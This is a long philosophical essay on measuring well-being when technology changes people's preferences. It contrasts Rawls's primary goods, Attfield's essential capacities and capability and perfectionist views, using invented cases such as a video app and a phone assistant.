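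Each item on the list is connected to these interests. Liberty of conscience and freedom of thought allow a citizen to work out what she believes and to change her mind. Freedom of movement and choice of occupation let her act on the change. Positions of responsibility let her exercise her capacity for self-government, and income helps with almost any aim. The social bases of self-respect give her the confidence to pursue her aims at all. Rawls also appeals to the highest-order interests to explain why the basic liberties take priority over income.

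Rawls no longer relies on what people happen to want to draw up the list of primary goods. He rejects the method of surveying people's final ends and asking what means they all require, because people may share few ends or none, and any they share may be of no use to a theory of justice. He still draws on general facts about human abilities, upbringing and dependence on others, but only after he has settled on a conception of the person.

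In section 15 of the 1971 edition, Rawls described the use of primary goods as an agreement to compare people by things that they "all prefer more of". In the revised edition, he changed this to things that "they all normally need to carry out their plans". But he kept the sentence about what a rational man wants, so the revised section justifies the use of primary goods by both preference and need. He says in the preface that the 1982 essay gives the fuller statement.

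Rawls also changed his treatment of self-respect, another point on which Attfield criticises him. In section 15 the good is a sense of one's own worth, which is a state of mind, but the 1982 list includes only the social bases of that state. A chatbot that flatters its users might raise their sense of their own worth without changing how institutions treat them, which would not count as a gain on the later list.

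### Three ways the list could change

Suppose everyone's phone comes with an assistant that handles letters, shopping and news. After ten years, most users no longer mind who reads their messages, and few care whether they are free to criticise the government. Nobody has threatened or lied to them. Whether liberty and privacy are still primary goods depends on what we think makes something a primary good.

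If the list of primary goods rests on human psychology, as in the 1971 account, the users' indifference to liberty matters, though less than one might expect. A few indifferent people don't affect the list, because Rawls is talking about what people normally want. Widespread indifference can also be mistaken, since liberty is useful to users whose aims a hostile government could frustrate, whether they realise it or not. Liberty's place on the list is in doubt only if the assistant has changed the users' aims so thoroughly that none of their plans would go better with more liberty. A defender of the 1971 account would then have to remove liberty from the list or reply that the users might one day want to change their plans. That reply is a good one, but it appeals to the value of being able to revise one's aims, which is part of the later justification.

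The list also depends on social and technical conditions, since these determine how useful a means is. Money is of little use where there is nothing to buy. A secret ballot matters more to a tenant whose landlord might evict him for his vote. When letters were on paper, people with no legal right to privacy still had much of it in practice, because nobody had time to read every letter. Software that can read every message makes the legal right more important.

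A technology can therefore change which means people need without changing what they want, and both of Rawls's justifications allow for this. The users' indifference to privacy is at most a clue that they need it less. They may have stopped caring because nobody can harm them any longer by reading their messages, in which case privacy has become less important. If the danger has grown, they are mistaken to care less. An assessor can find out which is the case by investigating the danger, without a theory of welfare.

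On the later account, the list depends above all on a conception of the person. People with the two moral powers need liberty to exercise them, even if they lose interest in it. In a footnote to the 1982 essay, Rawls calls the basic liberties in effect inalienable. Citizens can't waive them by agreement, and a wish to limit other people's liberties has no weight, however many people share it. The assistant's users would keep their claim to free speech even if none of them wanted it.

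People who reject this conception of the person, however, lose Rawls's reason for accepting the list. A devout woman who regards doubt as a temptation may not count the ability to revise her faith among her highest interests. Rawls requires citizens to accept the conception, at least implicitly, as an ideal underlying their public principles, though he doesn't claim to have found it by observing what people care about. His account therefore still depends partly on people's attitudes. If the assistant made people stop caring about being free and equal citizens, the change would still be bad by Rawls's standard, but fewer people would be willing to apply that standard.

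The label "preference-based" doesn't fit either version very well, because in both a person's score is her share of certain goods, and satisfying more of her wants doesn't raise it. The 1971 version does rest on preferences, since it lists liberty and income as things that rational people would want whatever their aims. These general, idealised preferences are much more stable than a taste for clips or books, but a strong enough influence could still change them.

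The label is misleading for the later version. Rawls writes in the 1982 essay that citizens' needs are "objective in a way that desires are not". He derives these needs from a moral ideal that consists largely of two capacities, so his later view has something in common with capacity-based accounts. The main difference is that he measures the means people have for developing and using these capacities rather than the capacities themselves.

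### Bare persons

Rawls has a further argument against comparing people by their preferences, aimed at an idea that resembles extended preferences. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm suggested that all people have the same fundamental preferences. If two people seem to want different things, some difference between them, such as their upbringing or temperament, must explain it. We can include that difference in what they are comparing, so that each of them ranks combinations of circumstances and character. Once we have included every such difference, their rankings must agree.

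Rawls's essay takes a formal version of the idea from another economist, Kenneth Arrow, who did not himself accept the theory of justice that Rawls builds on it:

*w* = *u*(*x*, *y*)

Here *x* lists a person's circumstances, including her income and liberties, *y* lists her own features, such as her abilities, desires and final ends, and *w* is her overall well-being. The function *u* is the same for everybody, and Rawls calls it a shared highest-order preference.

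The formula makes it easy to see how changing someone's wants could count as helping her. Even if *x* stays the same, *w* can rise through a change in *y*. Citizens who accepted *u* would have reason to adjust their own desires and characters until they reached a higher place in the ranking, and a company that did this for them would be doing them a favour. For comparison, Rawls writes his own index as

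*g* = *f*(*x*ᵢ, *p*)

where *x*ᵢ is the bundle of primary goods that person *i* holds and *p* stands for the features of free and equal citizens. Rawls assumes that everyone has these features to the minimum sufficient degree, so *p* is a constant. A change in someone's desires therefore has no effect on *g*. For the same reason, *g* doesn't register a decline in her moral powers if she stays above the minimum, or Amartya Sen's point that people convert the same means into different results.

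Rawls objects that people who accepted a shared highest-order preference would not be really committed to any of their aims. They would be ready to give up any conviction, friendship or loyalty for a life that ranked higher in overall satisfaction. He calls them "bare persons", and thinks they make psychological sense only if, as Henry Sidgwick believed, the good is agreeable feeling.

Voorhoeve's hedonist, whose change of taste posed no problem for the preference-satisfaction view, is almost a bare person. Most people are more like Paul in the things they care about most, so the view works best for the preferences that matter least to them.

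Rawls imagines a society with two groups to show what he thinks real disagreement is like. One values gentleness, the contemplation of nature and careful stewardship of it. The other enjoys risk, rivalry and adventure. Each finds the other's way of life distasteful, and no common ranking has a place for both. But they can still agree on everyone's liberties and on what counts as a fair share of income.

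A defender of preference satisfaction can escape this argument by replacing the shared ranking with each person's own ranking of lives. But the defender then has to choose between the rankings of Paul the artist and Paul the banker, which is the problem Voorhoeve raised. Rawls's description of bare persons is also rather extreme. Someone can want to lose her fear of flying, or to enjoy her job more, without being ready to trade away her friends.

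### Responsibility for ends that a company formed

Rawls refuses extra income to the man who needs expensive wine because he thinks citizens can take responsibility for their ends. In the 1982 essay, he divides responsibility between society, which secures the basic liberties, fair opportunities and a fair share of other means, and individuals, who adjust their aims to what they can expect to have. People with modest tastes have presumably made that adjustment already. He says it would be unfair to give them less to protect others from the consequences of their own lack of foresight or self-discipline.

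This assumes that people can regulate and revise their ends. Suppose the man can't do without a mobile game, rather than wine, and spends £300 a month on it. Its designers tried thousands of variations to find the one that would keep players like him paying.

The man is not excused just because other people formed his taste. Parents, schools and friends help form nearly everyone's tastes, and Rawls claims only that citizens have "some part" in forming their own. It matters more whether the man can still change. If he would cut down after looking at his bank statement, he is in much the same position as the wine lover. But if the game has damaged his ability to stop and reconsider, Rawls's assumption no longer holds for him. The argument from fairness is weaker too, because "lack of foresight" poorly describes someone whose weaknesses a team of specialists has studied. People pay little attention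 to how their habits form, so few users are likely to foresee such a change.

If the man is responsible for his taste, his fellow citizens don't owe him a larger income because his hobby is expensive. But the company may still have treated him badly, and the law may still have reason to restrict it. For Rawls, society's responsibilities include maintaining conditions in which people can form and revise their aims. He could therefore consistently support restrictions on the game while denying that society should pay for the man to play it.

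Arneson, in *Rawls, Responsibility, and Distributive Justice*, argues that the division between what society owes people and what they must answer for breaks down even without such products. Rawls denies that justice should reward effort, because people's willingness to make an effort depends on their family and social circumstances. Yet he expects them to take responsibility for their ends, which depend on those circumstances too. Income also reflects both choices and luck. Arneson gives the example of Alfred Doolittle, the idler in Shaw's *Pygmalion*. If Doolittle is poor because he prefers leisure, Rawls's definition puts him in the same group as people who can barely find work. Rawls has proposed counting leisure as a primary good, but Arneson replies that the theory still mixes inequalities people can't control with those that result from their choices.

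Arneson considers repairing the theory with a "canonical moment" at the start of adulthood. Society would ensure that people had fair prospects at that point, then hold them fully responsible for their choices and for later influences on their values. A woman who installs the video app at thirty would be responsible for whatever it does to her tastes, while someone who started using it at eleven would have a much better excuse. The rule would be quite easy to apply, but it is too harsh on adults, because at any age a product can weaken a person's ability to reconsider.

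### Ways of life that the list may favour

Rawls hoped that people with very different ideals could accept his list of primary goods. In 1973, Thomas Nagel and Adina Schwartz argued that the list was less neutral than it seemed. Nagel objected that primary goods suit individual plans better than conceptions of the good that depend on particular relations between people. Schwartz criticised the assumption that everyone prefers more wealth to less. She argued that a person who discovered she was a socialist would not accept a society built on that preference.

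The video app illustrates Nagel's point. If a musician's quartet breaks up because the others would rather watch clips, she loses something important, but her liberties and income don't change.

Rawls replied in "Fairness to Goodness" (1975) that by wealth he meant command over exchangeable means, which religious communities and cooperatives need as much as individuals do. He distinguished wanting a fair share of wealth from wanting to be rich. He also denied that a just society has to be equally favourable to every way of life, and he questioned whether we should regret the passing of one that can't keep its followers under conditions of freedom and mutual toleration.

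This answers Schwartz better than it answers Nagel. A socialist can pool her money with others or give it away, but the musician can't bring her quartet back by spending her own income differently. The remark about ways of life that die out is also less convincing if products designed to hold people's attention helped to end them. A choir that loses its members to a video app has not necessarily failed a fair test. On his later account, Rawls could ask whether the members left after thinking about what they wanted or because the app made it harder to think about that. But that account is openly less neutral than the first, since it gives special importance to the ability to examine and revise one's aims.

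In "Primary Goods Reconsidered" (1990), Arneson objects to measuring means at all. People value liberty and money for what they can do with them, so a measure that counts only these means seems incomplete. He would instead compare people's opportunities to satisfy their rational preferences. This also leaves room for responsibility, since society can give people equal opportunities for welfare and let them live with the results of their choices. Rawls therefore can't defend primary goods just by saying that people are responsible for their ends.

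Arneson's objection is strong when people's wants are stable. But if a product changes those wants, he has to say which rational preferences determine what an opportunity is worth. Paul the artist and Paul the banker, for example, would value a place at business school very differently. Primary goods are a cruder measure, but using them doesn't require choosing between preferences.

### Combining the goods into one index

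To say who is worst off overall, Rawls has to combine several goods into one number. In section 15, he argues that this is easier than it looks. Everyone has the same basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity, so nobody needs to weigh these against income. Only authority, income and wealth vary, and their exact weights matter only for the least advantaged group. To find those weights, we imagine a representative member of that group and ask which combination of goods it would be rational for her to prefer. Rawls admits that this relies on intuitive estimates.

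The index of primary goods also relies on preferences, because its weights depend on what we think it rational for people to prefer. In an invented example, a society can organise warehouse work in two ways. Plan A pays £30,000 a year and scores 2 out of 10 for authority, because workers have little say in how the warehouse runs. Plan B pays £26,000 and scores 6. The index adds income in thousands of pounds to the weighted authority score. If authority has a weight of 2, plan A scores 34 and plan B scores 38. Suppose that software then takes over all the decisions in the warehouse, and after a few years the workers no longer care about having a say. If we now think it rational for them to give authority a weight of only 0.5, plan A scores 31 and plan B scores 29. The ranking has reversed, although the pay and authority under each plan have not changed.

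The later justification is meant to prevent this, because the weights are supposed to reflect citizens' interest in their moral powers. The workers still need some control over their working lives, whether or not they want it. But Rawls doesn't explain why this interest would give a weight of 2 rather than 0.5. Apart from constraints such as the priority of liberty, he sets aside the general problem of the index in the 1982 essay and expects a society to fill in the details once it knows its circumstances. For most of the essay he uses income and wealth alone. He acknowledges that these presumably can't settle the choice between a private-property democracy and democratic socialism, which also depends on the importance of authority and the social bases of self-respect.

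Rawls cites the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who showed that using income alone also conflicts with the Pareto principle. This principle says that a change is an improvement if it makes someone better off by her own preferences and nobody worse off. If all the workers wanted shorter hours for less pay and got them, for example, an index of income would record a loss. Rawls doesn't think this is a serious problem, because he gives people's preferences only a subordinate role in questions of justice.

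Capacity-based accounts also have a weighting problem. This makes Rawls's account awkward for assessing technology, because new systems often raise people's incomes while reducing their control over their work. His later view gives a reason not to settle such cases by asking workers how much they still mind the loss of control, but it doesn't determine how much extra pay would make up for it.

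## Attfield's essential capacities and related accounts

Rawls's later justification for primary goods rests on two human capacities, but he compares people by the means they have for using those capacities. The British philosopher Robin Attfield looks at the capacities directly. On his view, the warehouse workers lose something when software takes over their decisions, even if they no longer mind.

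Attfield started from Aristotle, who assumed in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people do well by developing the capacity that sets them apart, which is reason. In his 1974 article "On Being Human", Attfield argued that people must be able to reason about what to believe and what to do in order to live well. In *A Theory of Value and Obligation* (1987), he added many more capacities and made flourishing part of a consequentialist theory, in which the rightness of actions depends on their foreseeable results. He revised his main definition in *Value, Obligation and Meta-Ethics* (1995) and looked back over the whole theory in his 2024 article. He uses "flourishing" and "well-being" to mean the same thing, so this is a theory of welfare.

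### What makes a capacity essential

Under the 1995 definition, a capacity is essential to a species if and only if the species would lose its current identity if most of its members lacked that capacity. We apply the test by imagining a population in which hardly anybody can, for example, perceive their surroundings, and asking whether we would still recognise it as human.

The test applies to species, so it doesn't imply that a blind person is less than human. Attfield adopted this wording after the philosopher Fred Feldman criticised an earlier version, which could give the wrong result for an untypical group within a species. If an inherited condition left most people on a remote island blind, they would still be human, and sight would still be an essential human capacity because most members of the species can see.

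The same definition covers other living things. Gazelles need to be able to run fast, and oaks need to be able to grow tall, photosynthesise and produce acorns. Palmer points out in *Attfield and Animals* that this makes flourishing much broader than pleasure or satisfied preferences, since a tree can do well or badly without experiencing anything.

Attfield departs from Aristotle in separating essential capacities from distinctive ones. Many animals can move and see, but these capacities are still essential to us. Cooking is distinctive of humans, but a people who never cooked would still be human. Gilabert, in *Perfectionism and Dignity*, gives further reasons not to base welfare on what is unique to humans. Pleasure plausibly contributes to our well-being even though other animals feel it, and humans may be the only animals that deliberately torment others psychologically, which is not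 a good thing. If machines could reason as well as people, reasoning would no longer be distinctive of us, but losing it would be just as bad.

Attfield also distinguishes generic capacities from specific ones. Playing the cor anglais is not an essential capacity, but creativity, of which it is one form, may well be. When the philosopher John White suggested that the theory would make eating hamburgers an essential capacity, Attfield replied that the essential capacity is eating in general.

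Reading is a harder case. Most people who have ever lived could not read, yet they were undoubtedly human, so reading does not seem to be an essential capacity. The woman with the video app has lost interest in books, but on Attfield's measure this matters only if it reflects some more general loss, such as being less able to follow a long argument. If she replaces her history books with equally demanding lectures, she may have lost nothing essential. The theory therefore allows for changing customs, but it can also leave out losses people care about a great deal.

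Attfield's wording does not make clear how strict the test is. Under his 1995 definition, a species would not be the same species if most of its members lacked any one essential capacity. In the 2024 article, he also says that a species lacking most of these capacities would not be recognisably human, which is easier to accept. Most people would probably consider a species human if it were just like ours but had no sense of taste, but not if it could not perceive, move or reason.

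### The argument from capacities to flourishing

Attfield has used the following argument mainly to defend the value of meaningful work:

1. To flourish as a member of a species involves being able to exercise all or most of its essential capacities.
2. The capacity for meaningful work is an essential human capacity.
3. So being able to exercise the capacity for meaningful work is part of human flourishing.

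Any other essential capacity could replace meaningful work in this argument. The conclusion is weaker than it may look, however, because of the words "all or most" in step 1. If there were ten essential capacities and a person needed eight of them to flourish, somebody who lacked only the capacity for meaningful work would still flourish. Attfield accepts this kind of result, and says that blind and paraplegic people have often flourished by developing their other capacities. Step 3 therefore means that being able to do meaningful work counts towards flourishing and that losing this ability is a harm, not that nobody can flourish without it.

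The weaker conclusion is enough for assessing technology, because an assessor wants to know whether a product leaves its users better or worse off, and a product can make someone worse off without stopping her from flourishing overall.

Step 1 is the more controversial premise. In its support, Attfield argues that an account of human well-being that ignored movement or perception would soon seem deficient, and he compares humans with other species. Something has clearly gone wrong for a gazelle that can't run. These arguments make the premise plausible but don't prove it, and they won't convince people who think welfare depends only on how life feels.

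### The list

Attfield's list has grown over the years, and he doesn't claim that it is complete. It includes:

- growth and movement;
- perception, including sight, hearing and taste;
- theoretical reasoning, about what to believe, and practical reasoning, about what to do;
- autonomy, including the ability to determine the course of one's own life;
- self-creation, the ability to shape one's own character and future to some degree;
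- meaningful work.

Attfield argues that people value autonomy for more than the pleasure it brings. He cites Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that would give its users any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. Most people would refuse to spend their lives in it, and Attfield thinks one reason is that they would no longer be running their own lives. He holds that a person can rationally prefer opportunities for autonomy to pleasure when she has to choose between them.

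He defines meaningful work as free productive activity in which the worker's skill or judgement contributes to the product and the worker endorses the activity's standards and purpose. The product can be a table, a work of art or a theory. Work can be meaningful even if it does not further the worker's main goals in life, and even if she does it partly for pay and companionship.

The warehouse workers no longer meet the skill and judgement condition once the software decides everything, whatever they feel about it. The endorsement condition does depend on their attitudes, so an employer could get workers to meet it by persuading them that a pointless job is worth doing. The job still wouldn't be meaningful if it required no skill or judgement. Attfield (2001), in *Meaningful Work and Full Employment*, defends full employment as most people's best chance of both meaningful work and self-respect,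 and welcomes the fact that new technology had not caused mass unemployment in Western societies.

Attfield argues that self-respect is valuable in itself, and suggests that it too involves an essential capacity, the capacity to live up to one's own standards. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls makes self-respect depend on having a plan of life, but Attfield thinks people can respect themselves without one if they have some priorities they care about. A carpenter who has never thought beyond next year may still refuse to do shoddy work or let down a friend. Attfield's view seems closer to how most people live, and it implies that someone who no longer has a plan of life because of a product's influence may still respect herself.

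Attfield leaves out self-realisation in the sense of developing one's individual talents and inclinations. Many cultures discourage it or make it impossible, yet the people in them are plainly human.

### Abilities, needs, health and happiness

Attfield has an answer to the problem of harmful capacities, because flourishing requires the ability to exercise essential capacities, not their constant use. Any recognisably human species has the physical and psychological abilities that make it possible to hurt others. People need those abilities to flourish, but they can use them in sport instead of violence.

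For the same reason, the account leaves people considerable freedom to spend their time as they like. If the woman with the app could still read history and play music whenever she chose, she has not lost any essential capacity by preferring clips. Her position is different if she has lost the ability through disuse.

Attfield also distinguishes needs that are means to flourishing from needs that are parts of it. Food, drink, clothing and shelter are means, since nobody flourishes for long without them. David Brink, an otherwise sympathetic reviewer, proposed treating such goods as flexible assets for exercising essential capacities, which is close to Rawls's description of primary goods. Attfield accepts this for food and shelter, but not for autonomy and self-respect, which people need because they are part of flourishing.

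Fardell (2020), in *Conceptualising Capabilities and Dimensions of Advantage as Needs*, makes a similar distinction while defending the concept of need against the economist Amartya Sen. Sen had objected that needs are minimal material requirements and that the concept leaves people passive. Fardell replies that something can be a need because it is a necessary part of a good life. People can also need to do things, Fardell argues, and others cannot do all of these things for them.

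This matters for technologies that do things for people. If a need is only a means, any substitute that produces the same result will meet it, so someone who needs dinner can eat a meal that a machine cooked. But an assistant that made excellent decisions about her career, friends and politics could not meet her need for autonomy in the same way, because she needs to be able to make decisions herself.

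Attfield adds some degree of health and of happiness, meaning feelings of happiness. Both are closely connected with the capacities, since people stay healthy partly by using their bodies and are happy partly because they know what they can do. Happiness also depends on getting what one wishes for, so satisfied preferences enter the theory here. If the app has made the woman happier, that counts in its favour.

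Attfield thinks a person can flourish without complete health or happiness. He cites Ludwig Wittgenstein, who suffered a good deal but said when he was dying that he had had a good life. But Attfield thinks few enslaved people could have flourished. He doesn't say exactly how much happiness flourishing requires, so we can't use his theory to work out precisely how much an increase in enjoyment is worth if some capacity declines at the same time.

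### Interests that do not depend on preferences

Attfield's theory conflicts most directly with preference satisfaction over whether people can have interests that don't depend on what they want. Attfield discusses this in *Preferences, Health, Interests and Value* (1995), a reply to the philosopher Frederik Kaufman. Kaufman had argued that if trees have interests, machines must too, because both appear to have ends. He concluded that only beings capable of preferences have interests.

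Attfield replies that the capacity for preferences is sufficient but not necessary for having interests, and his main example is health. A plant can be healthy or diseased without wanting anything, and a person's health can improve or decline while she is asleep or in a coma. He reasons that anything capable of health and illness can be benefited and harmed, and therefore has interests.

Attfield doesn't think machines have a good of their own. We can damage and repair a lawnmower, but we can't injure or heal it. Human purposes determine what counts as a good lawnmower, whereas a tree's good comes from its own nature. Kaufman had objected that it is arbitrary to make interests depend on how an organism came into being. Attfield agrees that an organism generated spontaneously would have the same interests as an identical one with ancestors, because its interests depend on its capacities to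 grow, maintain itself, reproduce and be healthy.

Attfield also considers Kaufman's example of creatures that can believe, know and reason but care about nothing. Attfield thinks they would still have an interest in true beliefs and sound conclusions, and that deceiving them could harm them. If that is right, a product that misleads people can harm them even if they never come to care about the truth.

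The example of sleep is less persuasive than it looks. People keep their preferences when they fall asleep, so a defender of preference satisfaction can say that illness harms a sleeping woman because she wants to be well. This reply doesn't work for plants, which have no preferences, but a defender could answer that the good of a plant is too unlike human welfare to show much about it.

A better test case is someone who has stopped caring about her health. Suppose a woman plays a game on her phone until three every morning. After two years she has high blood pressure, and she sincerely says she would rather have the game than her health. Many defenders of informed-preference accounts would say that she doesn't fully understand the risk. But she might be a doctor who understands it fully and wants other things now. Attfield can still say that her health is worse and that this is bad for her,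 while allowing that the game may have benefited her in other ways.

Attfield's argument against Kaufman makes it difficult to hold that every human interest depends on preferences, but it doesn't show that autonomy and meaningful work are interests of the same kind as health. Nearly everyone accepts that illness is bad even for people who don't mind it, but fewer people would say the same about being unable to do meaningful work. For autonomy and meaningful work, Attfield has to rely on the argument from essential capacities.

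### Self-creation when a system shapes what people want

Most of the capacities on Attfield's list have little to do with induced preference change. An app can alter someone's tastes without affecting her ability to hear or walk. Self-creation is the exception, because people use it to decide what to do about their own wants.

Attfield takes the term "self-creation" from the philosopher Jonathan Glover. Self-creation involves taking responsibility for one's actions, beliefs and attitudes, and developing an identity through one's earlier choices. In the 1995 book, Attfield quotes Gerald Dworkin's description of autonomy as a clear account of it. Dworkin describes a capacity to reflect critically on one's preferences and desires, and to accept or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences and values. Attfield thinks people have this capacity even in conformist societies.

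An assessor who uses self-creation to evaluate technologies that shape preferences doesn't have to choose between users' earlier and later wants. Instead, she checks whether users can still examine their wants and do something about them. Users may lose this ability and still be satisfied, or keep it even if their tastes change completely.

Imagine two women who use the video app and now prefer clips to books. On holiday, one realises she hasn't opened a book since spring. She wonders whether she minds, thinks about what she used to get from reading, and decides she doesn't miss it. She could have gone back to reading if she had decided otherwise. The other can't keep her mind on the question for more than a minute before she reaches for her phone. Both have the same preferences and are equally satisfied, but only the second has lost a capacity that Attfield counts as part of flourishing.

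This also helps distinguish the app from the music teacher. A good teacher changes what a child wants, but also teaches her to listen critically to her own playing and to persist when it goes badly. These skills make her better at judging what is worth doing, including whether to carry on with music. A bad teacher might produce an equally strong desire to practise by making the child afraid to disappoint him, but this would leave her less able to question what she wants.

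Paul the artist and Paul the banker can both reflect on their lives and change them, so neither is worse off in his capacity for self-creation. An assessor would have to compare the two lives by their other capacities and by Paul's health and happiness. She would not need to put the artist's 0.8 and the banker's 1 on a common scale, but she would also leave out the artist's strong wish not to become a banker, except where it affected his happiness. Anyone who thinks such a wish matters in its own right will find this a serious omission.

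The pill that someone slips into Paul's coffee is a harder case. It gives him new preferences but leaves him able to examine them, so if self-creation is an ability he has at a given moment, he still has it. If self-creation is something he does over his life, the pill has interfered with it, because his new outlook doesn't come from his own choices. Attfield's emphasis on ability favours the first reading, but his remark that earlier choices shape a person's identity favours the second. On the first reading, the measure can miss a covert change of preferences that leaves people able to reflect. We could still condemn whoever drugged Paul for deceiving him.

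Self-creation is hard to measure, since asking the woman with the app whether she approves of her own tastes would tell us little. It would be better to find out whether she can say what she has given up, whether new information ever changes her mind, and whether she can cut down after deciding to. The participants in the 2020 experiment on digital addiction who limited their own screen time could apparently still judge their habits, but needed some help to act on their judgement.

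Self-creation is very similar to the second of Rawls's moral powers. Rawls's index can miss a decline in that power, but Attfield's measure would record it because he counts the ability itself as part of a person's welfare. His measure is less sensitive to some other losses. If a government bans criticism, for example, citizens lose a primary good at once but may go on thinking for themselves for many years.

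### Capabilities

Sen introduced the idea of capability in a 1979 lecture, five years after "On Being Human". As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* explains, Sen calls the things people are or do, such as being well nourished or cycling to work, "functionings". A person's capability is the set of valuable functionings she has real access to. A person who is fasting may be as undernourished as someone who is starving, but she could choose to eat.

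Sen developed the capability approach partly because he thought preference satisfaction and primary goods both leave out something important. Adaptive preferences make satisfaction a poor guide to how people in harsh conditions are doing. Primary goods are also a poor guide, because people differ in what they can do with the same means. A standard bicycle provides no transport for a person without legs, even if she enjoys having it.

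Attfield's theory has much in common with the capability approach, but he lists several differences. In his terms, capacities are potentials, whereas capabilities are probably powers that people can use now. A violinist whose instrument is being repaired has the capacity to play but can't play tonight. The practical difference may be small, because flourishing on Attfield's theory requires being able to exercise one's capacities. But it isn't entirely clear how far this includes having the opportunity to exercise them. The woman whose musician friends now spend their evenings on the app can play as well as before, but has nobody to play with. Sen's approach counts this directly as a lost capability. Attfield could also count it as a loss if being able to exercise a capacity requires suitable company, though he says his approach applies less directly than Sen's to matters such as economic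 development.

Unlike Attfield, Sen also avoids talk of essences, as does Martha Nussbaum, the philosopher who developed the best-known alternative to Sen's version of the capability approach. Attfield admits that this was good strategy, because many philosophers reject any theory that mentions essences. But he thinks it leaves the capability approach without an argument like his for choosing which powers matter.

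Sen and Nussbaum disagree about how to choose which capabilities matter. Nussbaum derives a list of central capabilities from human dignity and wants constitutions to guarantee everyone a minimum level of each. Sen refuses to give a fixed list because he thinks the people concerned should decide through public reasoning and democratic procedures. He objects that a philosopher's list would ignore the values people may come to have.

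Sen's openness is a problem if technology is changing those values. If the users of the phone assistant voted on which capabilities matter, they might leave out privacy and the freedom to criticise the government. Sen has a partial answer, because he refers to lives that people "have reason to value", and public debate might show the users that they have overlooked something, but only if they can still take part in it. Nussbaum and Attfield would keep the relevant items on their lists whatever the users thought, which makes their standards more stable but gives the users less say.

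Attfield also points out that his account belongs to a consequentialist theory, which tells people to promote their own and others' flourishing. Supporters of the capability approach usually say that people, governments and other organisations should foster capabilities, and stress that those who benefit should act for themselves. Attfield thinks the approach has a disadvantage because it does not argue that agents ought to bring about the fulfilment of human powers, as well as health and happiness. One can accept his account of welfare without accepting this claim about duty.

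### Hurka's perfectionism

Perfectionists hold that a good life consists in developing and exercising characteristic human capacities. The philosopher Thomas Hurka defends a version of this view in *Perfectionism* (1993). He identifies human nature with the properties that are essential to humans and that they have only because they are living things. The second condition excludes trivial properties, such as taking up space, which humans share with stones. Hurka concludes that human nature is both physical and rational. People develop the physical side through bodily health and activity, and the rational side includes both knowledge and the successful pursuit of aims.

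Hurka, like Attfield, starts from what is essential to humans, but his theory is more demanding. On Attfield's account, a person who can think well about history but rarely does so has lost nothing essential. Hurka thinks her life would be better if she used the ability, and better still if she used it to a high standard. On his theory, a year of watching undemanding clips can therefore count against her life even if all her abilities remain intact.

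He presents his theory as an account of good human lives, not of what is good for the person living one. To use it as a measure of welfare, an assessor would have to add the claim that excellence benefits the person who achieves it. Many people would accept this about knowledge and friendship, but it is harder to accept if somebody achieves great things and is miserable. Attfield's account has an advantage here because it requires some happiness.

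Gwen Bradford, a more recent perfectionist, describes three parts of flourishing: a capacity, an activity that uses it and a result proper to that activity. Someone who reasons carefully about a question and gains knowledge has all three. The result alone is not enough. Someone who climbs Everest achieves something that a person flown to the top by helicopter does not, although both enjoy the same view.

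### Unused capacities as a loss

Avigail Ferdman applies this kind of perfectionism to digital technology in *Human Flourishing and Technology Affordances*. She lists the capacities to know, create, be sociable, act morally, use one's body and exercise willpower. She extends Bradford's account with the idea of an affordance, which is a possibility for action that an environment offers a particular person. A low wall affords sitting to an adult but not to a baby. A technology can change how easily people use their capacities by making some actions obvious and others unlikely.

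Ferdman is especially interested in privation, the absence of a good. A user who spends an evening on something that neither teaches nor occupies her has gained nothing, but she may not have suffered any positive harm. Ferdman argues that it is worse if her capacities decline or never develop. A person who has never learned to weigh evidence is likely to form false beliefs. She may also have wasted an ability she could have developed, and Ferdman counts this waste as bad in itself, even if she is happy and never notices.

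This gives perfectionists a way to criticise products that do no obvious harm. A chatbot may write a good essay for a user, but Ferdman denies that the essay's quality contributes to the user's flourishing, because the user has not exercised her own creativity. Ferdman allows that another user might develop her own ideas by asking the chatbot for objections to an early draft. Driverless cars could similarly discourage people from walking, and so reduce the small courtesies pedestrians show when they make room for one another, but they could also help people who are unable to drive.

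The claim about waste needs some limits. Nobody has time to develop every ability they were born with, and it would be odd to say that a busy surgeon's life is worse because she never learned the cor anglais. Ferdman's capacities are general enough to avoid most such cases, since the surgeon has plenty of other ways to use her skill and intelligence, but it is unclear how much use of each capacity is enough. Attfield avoids this problem to some extent by counting abilities rather than their use, but that makes him less ready to criticize a product that leaves abilities intact but unused.

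A second worry is that people can make up elsewhere for the activity a product replaces. Somebody who sends a delivery robot to the shop might spend the time saved at the gym. Ferdman replies that repeated actions can grow into practices that affect everyone. If most people travel by driverless car, planners may build streets that are unpleasant to walk on, and those who would rather walk lose the opportunity too. This reply is convincing only if technology changes habits and surroundings in these ways, and she acknowledges that her discussion of chatbots and driverless cars is speculative.

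Ferdman (2024), in *The Goodness of Technology and Digital Affordances*, responds to Ryan Wittingslow, who sees no good reason to treat digital technologies differently from others. A car or a calculator also changes which capacities people use. Ferdman largely accepts this, but thinks digital technologies deserve special attention because they spread quickly and can affect a whole society. She suspects they replace human activity more than other technologies do. Those that are easy to use, and sometimes addictive, may also weaken the willpower people need to develop their other capacities.

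Ferdman is also concerned that people may come to value their capacities less. Fitness apps and social media, for example, encourage users to care about what the software can count, such as steps or likes. People could then lose an ability without minding, and a preference-based measure might miss the loss. Ferdman only sketches this argument, and we would need evidence about particular products to show that they have such effects.

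## How the measures judge the same technology

Lost abilities are not the only thing on which the measures disagree, as a few invented cases show.

The video app leaves its user preferring clips to books, whereas the music service shifts a listener's taste from one kind of dance music to another without affecting anything she cares about in herself.

Suppose a firm makes its staff use a training program in which they look for flaws in arguments. One employee becomes much better at following and criticising long arguments. He never wanted to improve at this, and he still thinks the program wasted his time.

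Finally, suppose the phone assistant's users stop caring about privacy and free speech, and the government exploits their indifference. It lets the police read everyone's messages and bans criticism of ministers, and hardly anyone objects.

| Case | Earlier preferences | Later preferences | Primary goods as what rational people want (1971) | Primary goods as what citizens need (1982) | Essential capacities |
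|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video app | Worse (7 to 4) | Better (5 to 8) | No change | No change | Depends on whether she can still concentrate and reconsider |
| Harmless change of taste | Slightly better (6 to 7) | Slightly better (6 to 7) | No change | No change | No change, though she is a little happier |
| Unwanted gain in ability | Slightly worse (6 to 5) | Slightly worse (6 to 5) | No change | No change | Better |
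| Lost interest in privacy and liberty | Worse (7 to 3) | Better (6 to 7) | Worse, unless liberty has dropped off the list | Worse | Little immediate change |

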